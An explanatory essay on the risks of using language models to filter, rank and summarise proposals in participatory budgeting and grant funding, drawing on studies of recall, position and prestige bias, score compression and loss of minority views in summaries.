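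By this definition, whether two proposals are clones depends on how voters rank them. A language model usually has only the texts, so it can get merging wrong. "Allow dogs in the park" and "ban dogs in the park" differ by one word, but hardly anyone would rank them side by side. "Speed bumps on Cedar Road" and "slower traffic by the school" could be the same project, even though they have almost no words in common.

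A wrong merge can make a proposal lose its majority. Suppose a model merges bench proposals that together have 55 supporters, while 45 people support a playground. The 30 supporters of one bench proposal need backs and armrests, but the merged text doesn't mention them. If six of those 30 switch, the playground wins by 51 to 49.

### Choosing a shortlist by rule

Most of the theory of participatory budgeting starts once the ballot exists. *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting* (Rey, Endriss and de Haan, 2021) also models the earlier stage, in which people submit projects and a rule picks the shortlist. One of its rules is designed to represent participants equally. Another groups projects by similarity and takes a central project from each group.

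Representing people and including a variety of proposals can conflict. If members of a cycling club send in 60 of 100 proposals, a rule that represents people may give cycling many places, while a rule that looks for variety may give it one or two. Neither number measures how many residents want a cycle path. An operator who asks a language model for "a balanced shortlist" leaves the choice between these rules to the model.

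Rey and colleagues also analysed people's incentives when they decide what to submit. In the example with A, B and C, the 25 people who like C best get A, their last choice, if C is on the ballot. If they don't submit C, they get B, their second choice. Anyone who expects this has a reason to withhold a sincere proposal, and a filter can't restore a proposal that was never submitted.

### Four losses or eleven

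A filter's most important measure is often its recall, the share of proposals that should pass that it lets through. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) reports the recall of two filters on 959 applications to an Indian national funding programme. One filter looked for keywords chosen by hand to match the programme's focus on policy research. The other used an unnamed language model to judge whether each proposal's objectives fitted, and also excluded proposals that contained certain phrases.

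A human committee had sent 323 of the applications to expert review. The keyword filter kept 255 of these, a recall of 78.95%, and the language model kept 148, a recall of 45.82%.

Some of this gap arose because the language model was stricter than the keyword filter, passing 244 applications rather than 370. Even a perfect filter that passed only 244 would have missed 79 of the committee's choices. But the model missed 175, and it also had a larger share of wrong applications among those it passed than the keyword filter did. A different prompt or a better model could give quite a different result, so the study is best read as a warning about one plausible set-up.

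Now suppose that a city receives 200 proposals, of which 20 have majority support, and that each filter makes mistakes at the same rates as in India:

| | Keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Popular proposals kept | 16 | 9 |
| Popular proposals lost | 4 | 11 |
| Other proposals passed | 33 | 27 |
| Other proposals removed | 147 | 153 |
| Decisions that were correct | 82% | 81% |

The two filters are almost equally accurate, although one removes nearly three times as many popular proposals as the other. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 180 of the 200 proposals lack majority support, so a filter that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time.

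If the errors are unrelated to popularity, the keyword filter has a 21% chance of removing the city's most popular proposal, and the language model has a 54% chance.

### Why nobody complains about the missing proposals

If the language model filtered the proposals, the city's ballot would list 36, of which 27 would lack majority support. Voters can see these 27, find them a waste of time and vote them down, but they can't see the 11 popular proposals that the filter removed. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear that the filter is too lenient and may make it stricter, which would remove more of the proposals that voters support.

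Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that funders should judge such tools by the same asymmetry, because expert reviewers can correct a false acceptance but never see a false rejection. This is right as long as the experts have time to review the extra applications. It is less true of a ballot with 20 places, where a false acceptance takes a place from a better proposal.

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder that uses AI to reject biomedical applications, found a way to detect some of its false rejections. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which consists of three small language models trained on past applications and their review scores rather than prompted like a chatbot. The system flags an application only if all three models put it in the lowest class. Two people with experience of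 the programme then check it, and the application is kept if either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it.

In 2022 the foundation ran this system in the background while all 546 applications went through normal review. The models flagged 116 applications and the checkers saved 30 of them, which left 86 for rejection. One of those 86, which both checkers had agreed to discard, won funding in the normal process. Since only about 5% of applications succeed, the system would have rejected perhaps one winner in 30. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that this application was unlike the projects that usually win, and that the checkers may have felt pressure to agree with the algorithm.

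The foundation began to use the system for real in 2023:

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Saved by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (not acted on) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. In both live rounds, people overruled the models in more than a third of the flagged cases. But since 2023 nobody has been able to count the applications that would have won if they hadn't been filtered out, because rejected applications go no further unless someone reviews a sample of them.

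The foundation retrains the models every year and plans to treat applications discarded at this stage as further examples of weak ones. Wrongly rejecting a good application can therefore train the system to reject similar ones later.

Rejection may also discourage people from trying again. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt of early-career researchers in the Netherlands. Over eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers applied less often. Residents have much less at stake than researchers, but a resident whose idea disappears without explanation may well not send in another.

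### Models and human panels

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* tested six downloadable models on 2,267 applications from 2023, both successful and unsuccessful, that UKRI had shared with researchers. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Given two applications, it would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57 to 61% of the time.

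The model predicted human reviewers' judgments only weakly, but the reviewers were not much better at predicting each other's. The correlation between two individual reviewers was 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. Members of the final panels agreed with each other more, at 0.38, while the model's correlation with them was only 0.14. The panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably brought their judgments closer together. The model saw only two sections of each application, and much stronger models were available by late 2026.

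How much damage a weak correlation does depends on how many applications the funder rejects. The table gives a rough calculation for a model with a rank correlation of 0.26, assuming that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution:

| Share of applications rejected | Loss from the reviewers' top tenth, using the model | Loss using a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% | 20% |
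| 50% | 31% | 50% |

A funder that uses such a model to remove the weakest tenth of applications loses few of the best ones, but removing half loses almost a third of the best.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested models on 142 Swedish medical applications from the 1990s. The models predicted the experts' ranking almost as well from the title and summary alone, so Sandström and Thelwall call the scores pattern-based guesses, not evaluations. The two researchers still support using models for triage, the quick sorting of applications before full review, as long as people make the final decision.

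Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, had models compare pairs of proposals for experiments at a US neutron source. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the human rankings and cost less than a hundredth as much to produce. These proposals were all for three instruments at one laboratory, and similar proposals are probably easier for a model to rank than proposals on subjects as different as benches and bus lanes.

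All of these studies measure how closely models agree with experts. But someone running a public vote needs to know which proposals residents would support, and a model could match the experts perfectly and still misjudge this.

### CRANE's AI triage

The Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE) is an academic network led by Oxford University. It has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, according to CRANE's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK's cyber security research ecosystem*. In June 2026 CRANE invited its members to apply for grants of up to £50,000 from a total of about £580,000. The call closed on 31 July, and applicants were to hear by 11 September.

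On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any human read them. Academics were dismayed, and many criticised UKRI as well as CRANE. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed to review all the applications again. This is fairer than adding back a few of the rejected ones, because all the applications were competing for the same money.

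CRANE (2026) had warned applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", but few can have guessed that this might include rejection by a machine. The document also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The triage was technically compatible with the promise about the panel, which could still rank every application that reached it. But if no human read an application, no reviewer could be accountable for its assessment.

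The document did not identify the AI tool or give its instructions or cut-off. It listed seven criteria for the reviewers and panel members, from fit with the call to value for money, but did not specify which of them the AI would apply, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool removed weak applications or selected them little better than at random. The call's research topics included how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page describes the call as closed and has no statement about the triage or the reassessment.

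CRANE could correct the problem because it still had the applications and the projects were not due to start before October. The applicants also knew that they had lost and could discuss it with colleagues. A city that discovered the same problem after a vote would have to run the vote again or accept the result, and most of the people affected would be voters who never knew about the proposals they had missed.

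### The case for triage

Funders and cities may still need a filter. Applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*. If a panel has 100 hours to read 200 proposals, it can give each one half an hour. Removing a fifth of them raises this to 37 minutes, and removing half raises it to an hour. Tired or hurried readers also reject good proposals, so a light filter that loses a few may still improve the final choice. The figures above suggest that the case for removing half is much weaker, unless people check what the model rejects.

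Some of the "la Caixa" checkers thought the programme was too small to justify the system, and suggested a lottery among the applications that passed the first screening. The foundation refused because it estimates that around 30% of the applications that reach peer review are still immature. The researchers who tested the UKRI applications point out that where a funder already uses a lottery, even a weak model might do better. But a model trained on past winners may penalise unusual proposals, which a lottery would treat like any others.

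UKRI's own plans are more cautious than CRANE's triage. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reported in July that it wants to halve processing times by 2031. On 10 September, two weeks before the CRANE story broke, UKRI announced eight measures to be introduced from October:

- more limits on the number of applications in rounds that are likely to be crowded
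- larger and longer grants for government priorities
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess applications
- interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards
- more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals
- a test of triage by UKRI staff, who could reject applications without outside review
- a trial of weighted criteria, to balance excellence against the aims of each funding round
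- a trial of AI on past applications

Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". Under this plan, people do the triage, and no applicant can lose a grant because of the AI trial. The trial uses past decisions, so it can also show how many funded applications a model would have rejected, though not whether the original panels were right.

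Limits on applications save reviewers' time by making universities do the filtering. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, cites an earlier UKRI-commissioned review, which warned that universities may have less experience of selection and sometimes choose badly. UKRI would never receive the applications that universities wrongly held back, so it could not count these false rejections.

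## Ranking: biases in how models score and order proposals

A language model can rank the proposals that pass the filter in three ways. It can score each proposal separately, say from 1 to 10, and the operator then sorts them by score. It can compare proposals two at a time and pick the better of each pair. Or it can read the whole list and return it ordered from best to worst.

Scoring 1,000 proposals takes 1,000 requests. Comparing every pair takes 499,500, or twice that if the model sees each pair in both orders, so an operator would normally compare only a sample. Ordering the whole list takes a single request if all the proposals fit in one prompt.

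Comparing proposals looks easier for a model than scoring them, because it doesn't require a fixed standard for what a 7 means. But models also seem easier to distract when they compare. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers irrelevant features that the judging model favoured. This flipped about 35% of the pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for separate scores.

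### From pairs to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts don't form a ranking by themselves. The standard way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each proposal a strength s, and assumes that the chance of proposal i beating proposal j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose a language model compares the benches, the trees and the playground 30 times per pair. The benches beat the trees 20 to 10, the trees beat the playground 20 to 10, and the benches beat the playground 24 to 6. Strengths of 4 for the benches, 2 for the trees and 1 for the playground fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would also fit. Real results rarely fit exactly, so the software searches for the strengths at which each proposal's expected number of wins equals its actual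 number.

The formula always produces a ranking, even when the verdicts don't support one. If the benches beat the trees, the trees beat the playground and the playground beats the benches, each by 20 verdicts to 10, the three proposals get equal strengths. The operator sees a three-way tie and may never learn that the model's verdicts formed a cycle.

The formula also ignores the order in which the model saw each pair. *DIAL* (2026) describes how a Bradley-Terry model can include display order as an extra term. In the simplest version, the proposal that comes first has its strength multiplied by some number. If that number is 4, the first of two equally good proposals wins 80% of the time. Now suppose that the software always shows the earlier submission first, and that the playground came in first, then the trees, then the benches:

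| | No position bias | Earlier submission first, with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Benches v trees | 20–10 | 10–20 |
| Trees v playground | 20–10 | 10–20 |
| Benches v playground | 24–6 | 15–15 |
| Total wins for the benches | 44 | 25 |
| Total wins for the trees | 30 | 30 |
| Total wins for the playground | 16 | 35 |

The bias reverses the whole ranking. If the software instead shows each pair 15 times in each order, the benches beat the trees by about 18 to 12 and the ranking is correct again, though with narrower margins.

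### When the order decides the verdict

Position bias is a change in a model's judgment caused only by where an item appears in its input. Researchers measure it by showing the model the same pair twice, with the order swapped. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model changes its choice. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the model picks each option once on a flipped pair, so if one option is better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. An operator who shows the model each pair only once can't tell which pairs would have flipped.

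Flip rates can be very high for small models. On 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 76% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Not every flip is due to position, since a model that chose at random would flip half its verdicts without favouring either position.

The most extensive recent test comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, mostly on the quality of chatbot answers. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to one position when every pair appeared in both orders. A flipped pair gives both its wins to the same position, while any other pair gives one win to each. Leaving ties aside, the flip rate must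 therefore be at least twice the position bias:

| Model | Position bias | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38% |

Newer and more expensive models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the much older GPT-4o. Repeating the test with the options in the same order would not have exposed this bias, because a model that always picks the first option gives the same verdict every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time they saw the same input.

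A model can also flip often and still have a low figure in the middle column, if it favours the first place on some pairs and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, close to an even split, but 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant position bias.

The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of those 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where models compared summaries, it picked the second item both times in 83% of the cases that showed bias, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. An operator therefore can't correct for a model's bias using a figure measured on a different task.

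Scoring proposals separately doesn't fully avoid order bias, because the scoring instructions also list their criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that this order affected scores enough to change rankings. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased model tested, changing the order put a different item first in 21 to 38% of cases.

Order matters much less when a question has one correct answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options on a law school admission test changed only 0.5 to 6.2% of the answers of leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers, but they gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests the changes were random. A choice between benches and trees has no single correct answer, so it is probably more like the comparisons of chatbot answers.

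### Length and famous names

Length bias is a preference for longer texts regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 models. Studies from 2023 had reported large effects, so the bias seems to have nearly disappeared, at least for chatbot answers under the single set of instructions that Norman and colleagues tested.

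Language models still show prestige bias. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, changing only the author's details. All nine models favoured highly ranked universities, to varying degrees. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the same paper higher with a highly ranked university in about 26% of comparisons and with a lower-ranked one in about 7%; the rest were ties. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were about 15% and 7%. Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave both versions the same rating.

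The models also tended to favour senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in leading venues over authors with none. The effect of gender varied from model to model. Some written reviews mentioned the university openly. One treated an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon as a good sign, and another raised the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might lack resources.

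*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that an author's university had a small effect on how GPT-4o-mini scored papers. The researchers collected 402,500 responses from the model to ten published papers, with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the little-known universities scored about 1% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The share of recommended rejections rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. All ten papers were good enough to appear in a leading journal, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on papers closer to the threshold for acceptance.

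These studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on academic papers. The nearest equivalent in a city is probably a proposal with a well-known charity's or architect's name on it, ranked against one from an unknown resident. The city does not need to give the model either name.

### A taste for model-written text

A submitter can also gain an advantage from text that a model wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between a human and a model-written description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what. These are the results for text by GPT-4:

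| Type of item | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Human judgments help show whether models prefer model-written text because it is better. For papers and films, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's version, so quality may explain part of the models' preference, but it can't easily explain the result for products. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each type of text, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

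Position bias probably made the models' preference for model-written text look weaker than it was. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time and otherwise chooses the model-written text 90% of the time. Its overall preference for model-written text would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, even though it is 90% when the choice depends on content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that order determined the choice for a median of 40% of items in the 27 runs that recorded positions.

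Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than each writer's general appeal and each judge's general leaning would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). So the models seem to share a preference, and using one model to rank another's text would not remove it.

It is less clear which feature of the texts the models favour. In a published reply, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) points out that nothing in the experiment identified the author of a text, so the models may not have been responding to authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that models favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If that is the cause, the bias would also favour people who write conventionally over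 those who write in an unusual way. The same paper notes that models give lower scores to texts in languages with little training data.

Evidence from real peer review is more reassuring. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. At ICLR, reviewers who used a model seemed especially lenient towards papers written with a model's help, by almost 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Among reviews of the same paper, the difference shrank to 0.1 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Papers written with a model's help were more often weak, and reviewers who used a model were more lenient towards weak papers in general.

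People made the final judgment in most of those reviews, and they scored one paper at a time. A model comparing two short texts has little to judge besides the writing, which may be why Laurito and colleagues found a much stronger effect. Two-sentence pitches on a city website are more like the product descriptions in their study than like a conference paper.

### Kind scores and arbitrary cut-offs

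Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers. The model's average rating was 6.86 and the humans' was 5.70. The difference came mainly from papers that people rated low. ICLR papers that people rated at 3.5 on average got about 2.5 points more from the model, while those that people rated at 7.5 got slightly less.

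At ICLR, an average human rating of 5 roughly separated accepted from rejected papers. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same cut-off to the model's ratings, 479 of 500 rejected papers passed. A filter with such a cut-off would remove almost no proposals in the imaginary city.

Rankings become less useful when a model compresses its scores, so that good and bad proposals get nearly the same one. Adding one point to every score does no harm, because the order stays the same. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. The text of such reviews can also fail to distinguish good papers from weak ones. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), GPT-4o's reviews contained about as much praise for weak papers as for good ones, while human reviewers praised weak papers less.

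Zhu and colleagues also varied the instructions. Their standard prompt included example papers for each score. They then tried leaving the examples out, or telling the model to act as an extremely critical reviewer:

| Score | With examples | Without examples | Extremely critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 66% | 7% |
| 6 | 32% | 31% | 73% |
| 5 | 15% | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 7% |

Suppose a city with 1,000 proposals and 20 places on the ballot gets scores like these. With the standard prompt, 500 proposals tie for first place, so the score can't determine which 20 reach the ballot. That might depend on the order of submission or on how the sorting software handles ties. The critical prompt reduces the tie to 70, but if the ballot had 100 places, the last 30 would come from 730 proposals tied at 6.

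The operator can break ties by averaging scores from several runs of the model, but the decimals may be mostly noise. Suppose real differences in quality spread the scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The correlation between two runs is then 1²/(1² + 0.3²) = 0.92, and about 12 of the top 20 proposals would be the same in both. If compression shrinks the real differences to 0.3 points and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.5, and only three or four of the top 20 would be the same. Multiplying all the scores to spread them out wouldn't help, because it would increase the noise by the same factor.

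Another way to break ties is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with Ministral 8B, a small model whose ratings of accepted papers had tied in 94% of comparisons between stronger and weaker universities. Using the probabilities reduced ties to 5%, but the stronger university came out ahead in 69% of cases and the weaker one in 27%. A city that broke ties this way could bring in a prestige bias that the rounded scores had mostly hidden.

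Asking a model to order a whole list avoids ties, but the order can still vary between runs. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), seven models released by October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the sentences on a page by importance. The typical correlation between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across models. If rankings of 1,000 proposals were as stable, two runs of the least consistent model would share six or seven of their top 20, and two runs of the most consistent model would share about 15.

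People could still disagree with a stable ranking. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and human reviewers emphasised different strengths when reviewing papers. Novelty made up 29% of the strengths that people listed and 17% of those the model listed, while thorough experiments made up 29% of the people's list and 40% of the model's. The gap between human and model ratings was wider for papers on theory or the social side of machine learning than for more empirical work. A model with similar tendencies might rank a carefully costed plan above an original idea, which isn't necessarily wrong, but voters might have chosen differently.

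A model's success on one task is also a poor guide to its success on another. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models at matching human preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth at recognising objectively correct ones. A city could not infer from either result how well the model would rank proposals for benches and bus lanes.

### What position does to the vote

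Voters have position biases too. California provides unusually good evidence because it orders candidates by a new random alphabet in each election. In statewide races, the order rotates through 80 districts, so the same candidate is listed first in some districts and last in others.

*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect for major-party candidates but helped minor-party ones. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, being listed first raised major candidates' vote share by one to three percentage points, and it might have changed the winner in up to 12% of races. In nonpartisan races, it raised vote share by two or three points.

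Ho and Imai explain this with a simple model in which reading about each candidate takes effort. Voters stop reading when they no longer expect the next candidate to be worth the effort, so order should matter more when there are many options and little information about them. Participatory budgeting ballots often have both features, and no party labels to guide voters.

Local elections are perhaps the closest comparison. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) studied 29,076 nonpartisan local elections in California. Being listed first raised the chance of winning by just under 2.5 percentage points for white men and by almost nine for non-white women. The differences between groups were largest in races with many candidates. Candidates whom voters might otherwise overlook seem to gain the most from being listed first, and so to lose the most if a model ranks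 them low.

Letting voters choose or rank several proposals might help. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* reports that individual positions seem to matter less when people rank candidates. But some voters rank in patterns, such as straight down the page, and random ordering may not fully fix this.

Most of the ballots in these studies were short. The statewide races had about six candidates each, while a city's website may list hundreds of proposals. California's 2003 recall election had so many candidates for governor that the ballot ran over several pages. Ho and Imai's *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments* found no effect from appearing on the first page for the major candidates. But voters already knew those candidates from a heavily publicised campaign, which is rarely true of a local proposal, such as one for new benches.

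On a long list, a small bias in the scores has its largest effect at the top. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposals come from established organisations and half from individual residents. The two groups are equally good, and their scores follow a normal distribution, but the model marks every resident's proposal down slightly. Without the penalty, residents would have 50% of the places at every level. With it, they have:

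| Penalty, in standard deviations | Top 500 | Top 100 | Top 20 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 29% | 22% | 19% |

A penalty of 0.2 standard deviations is hard to notice across the whole list, but it leaves residents with between seven and eight of the top 20 places instead of ten. Someone who reads only the first five proposals would see fewer than two from residents.

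A small penalty matters more when a model compresses its scores into a narrow range. The 1% penalty in the study by Howell and colleagues would take 0.7 points off a score of 70. That is 0.05 standard deviations if the scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, but 0.2 if the standard deviation is 3.5 points.

The website can then reinforce the model's order. If people mainly read the proposals at the top, those proposals collect most of the likes, and re-sorting the list by likes will keep them there. Unlike a random ballot order, which gives every candidate the same chance of first place, a model's ranking may put the same kinds of proposals first every year.

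### Compared with human rankers

Human committees have many of the same faults. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for people from top universities. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, where two committees assessed the same papers. One committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

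So a biased model can still improve on a committee. But none of the prestige studies above had people and models judge the same papers under the same conditions, so they can't show which is more biased. People were clearly better than GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini at spreading out their scores.

An operator can test and correct a model more easily than a committee. Each request to a model starts afresh, so the operator can show it every pair of proposals in both orders, which removes much of the position bias. A committee that has discussed a proposal for benches before one for trees can't forget the discussion and start again in the opposite order. The operator can also measure the model's prestige bias before it ranks any real submissions, by having it rank the same proposals under different proposers' names.

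Hiding the names should work better with a model than with human reviewers, who often guess who wrote a paper. But GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers in the study by Howell and colleagues, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or news reports. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers. A model could likewise identify the well-known group behind a proposal if the group has campaigned on it for years.

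Models may also penalise unclear writing less than human reviewers do. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, poor presentation made up 24% of the weaknesses that human reviewers listed, but only 5% of those that GPT-5-mini listed. This could help residents who have a good idea but little practice at writing proposals. It would help less if they write in a language that the model handles badly, or if a neighbour's proposal has a smoother, model-written description.

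## Summarising: whose views survive and how options are worded

The summary that voters read may be a two-sentence description of one proposal, a digest of residents' comments, or a single text that replaces many similar proposals. The shorter the summary, the more the model has to leave out.

Suppose a city plans a vote on closing Cedar Road to cars, and asks a model to summarise 100 comments from residents for the ballot paper:

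| View | Comments |
|---|---|
| Close it, because children walk to school there | 60 |
| Keep it open, because the shops need passing trade | 30 |
| Close it only if disabled people can still be driven to the clinic | 6 |
| Close it only at weekends | 3 |
| Ambulances use it to reach a care home | 1 |

The most direct method is to put all 100 comments in one prompt and ask for a 150-word summary. If each view got space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the clinic condition would get nine words and the ambulances one or two. A model doesn't divide the words this strictly, but it has to leave something out, and points that few people make are the easiest to omit. Models can also miss information in the middle of a long input, so a comment's position in the file may affect whether it appears in the summary.

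The model can also summarise in stages, for example by summarising ten batches of ten comments and then summarising the ten summaries. Suppose each batch summary includes only points that at least two comments in the batch make. If the batches are random, the argument about trade appears in between eight and nine of the ten summaries on average, and the clinic condition in only one. Five times as many people raised trade as raised the clinic, but trade appears in about eight times as many summaries. If the second stage applies the same rule, it will usually drop the clinic condition. The first stage drops the point about ambulances, whichever batch it is in.

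A third method groups the comments first. Software turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and puts comments with similar embeddings in the same cluster. A model then names and summarises each cluster. The six comments about the clinic are mostly about closing the road, so they may end up in the same cluster as the 60. The summary would then list 66 residents in favour of closure. This is worse than leaving the six out, because it counts them as supporters of a plan they might vote against.

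### Unusual opinions in the summaries of 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure how much models neglect unusual views. The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and collected 300 written opinions on each from people in the United States. Five questions had two sides, such as support or oppose, and the other five were open-ended. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

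Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary. The judges had not contributed to the summaries, so a low rating for reflecting a judge's opinion could simply mean that nobody in the original group shared it.

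The researchers wanted to score many more summaries than people could read, so they tested whether language models could judge them instead. The models' ratings and comparisons agreed only weakly with people's, with correlations never above 0.4, and very small models did much worse than large ones. Operators should therefore not rely on one model to check whether another's summary is fair.

The researchers instead trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human judgments. On the remaining 20%, its judgments had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, which was better than any general-purpose model achieved but far from perfect. They used it to score summaries by 18 models, comparing each summary with every opinion that had gone into it. Overall scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number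 of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To find minority opinions, the researchers turned each opinion into an embedding and looked for isolated ones. They used a measure called the local outlier factor:

outlier factor = average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours / density around the opinion itself

The density is high where many opinions lie close together. An opinion surrounded by similar ones has a factor of about 1, and an isolated one has a higher factor. For questions with two sides, the researchers calculated the factor separately for supporters, opponents and people with no clear position, and labelled the most isolated tenth of each group as the minority.

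This definition covers people with unusual reasons, whichever side they are on. One of them thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. An opponent of tariffs who gave the usual arguments would not count, even if only a fifth of the group opposed tariffs. The results therefore apply more to the clinic and the ambulances on Cedar Road than to the 30 people who want to keep the road open.

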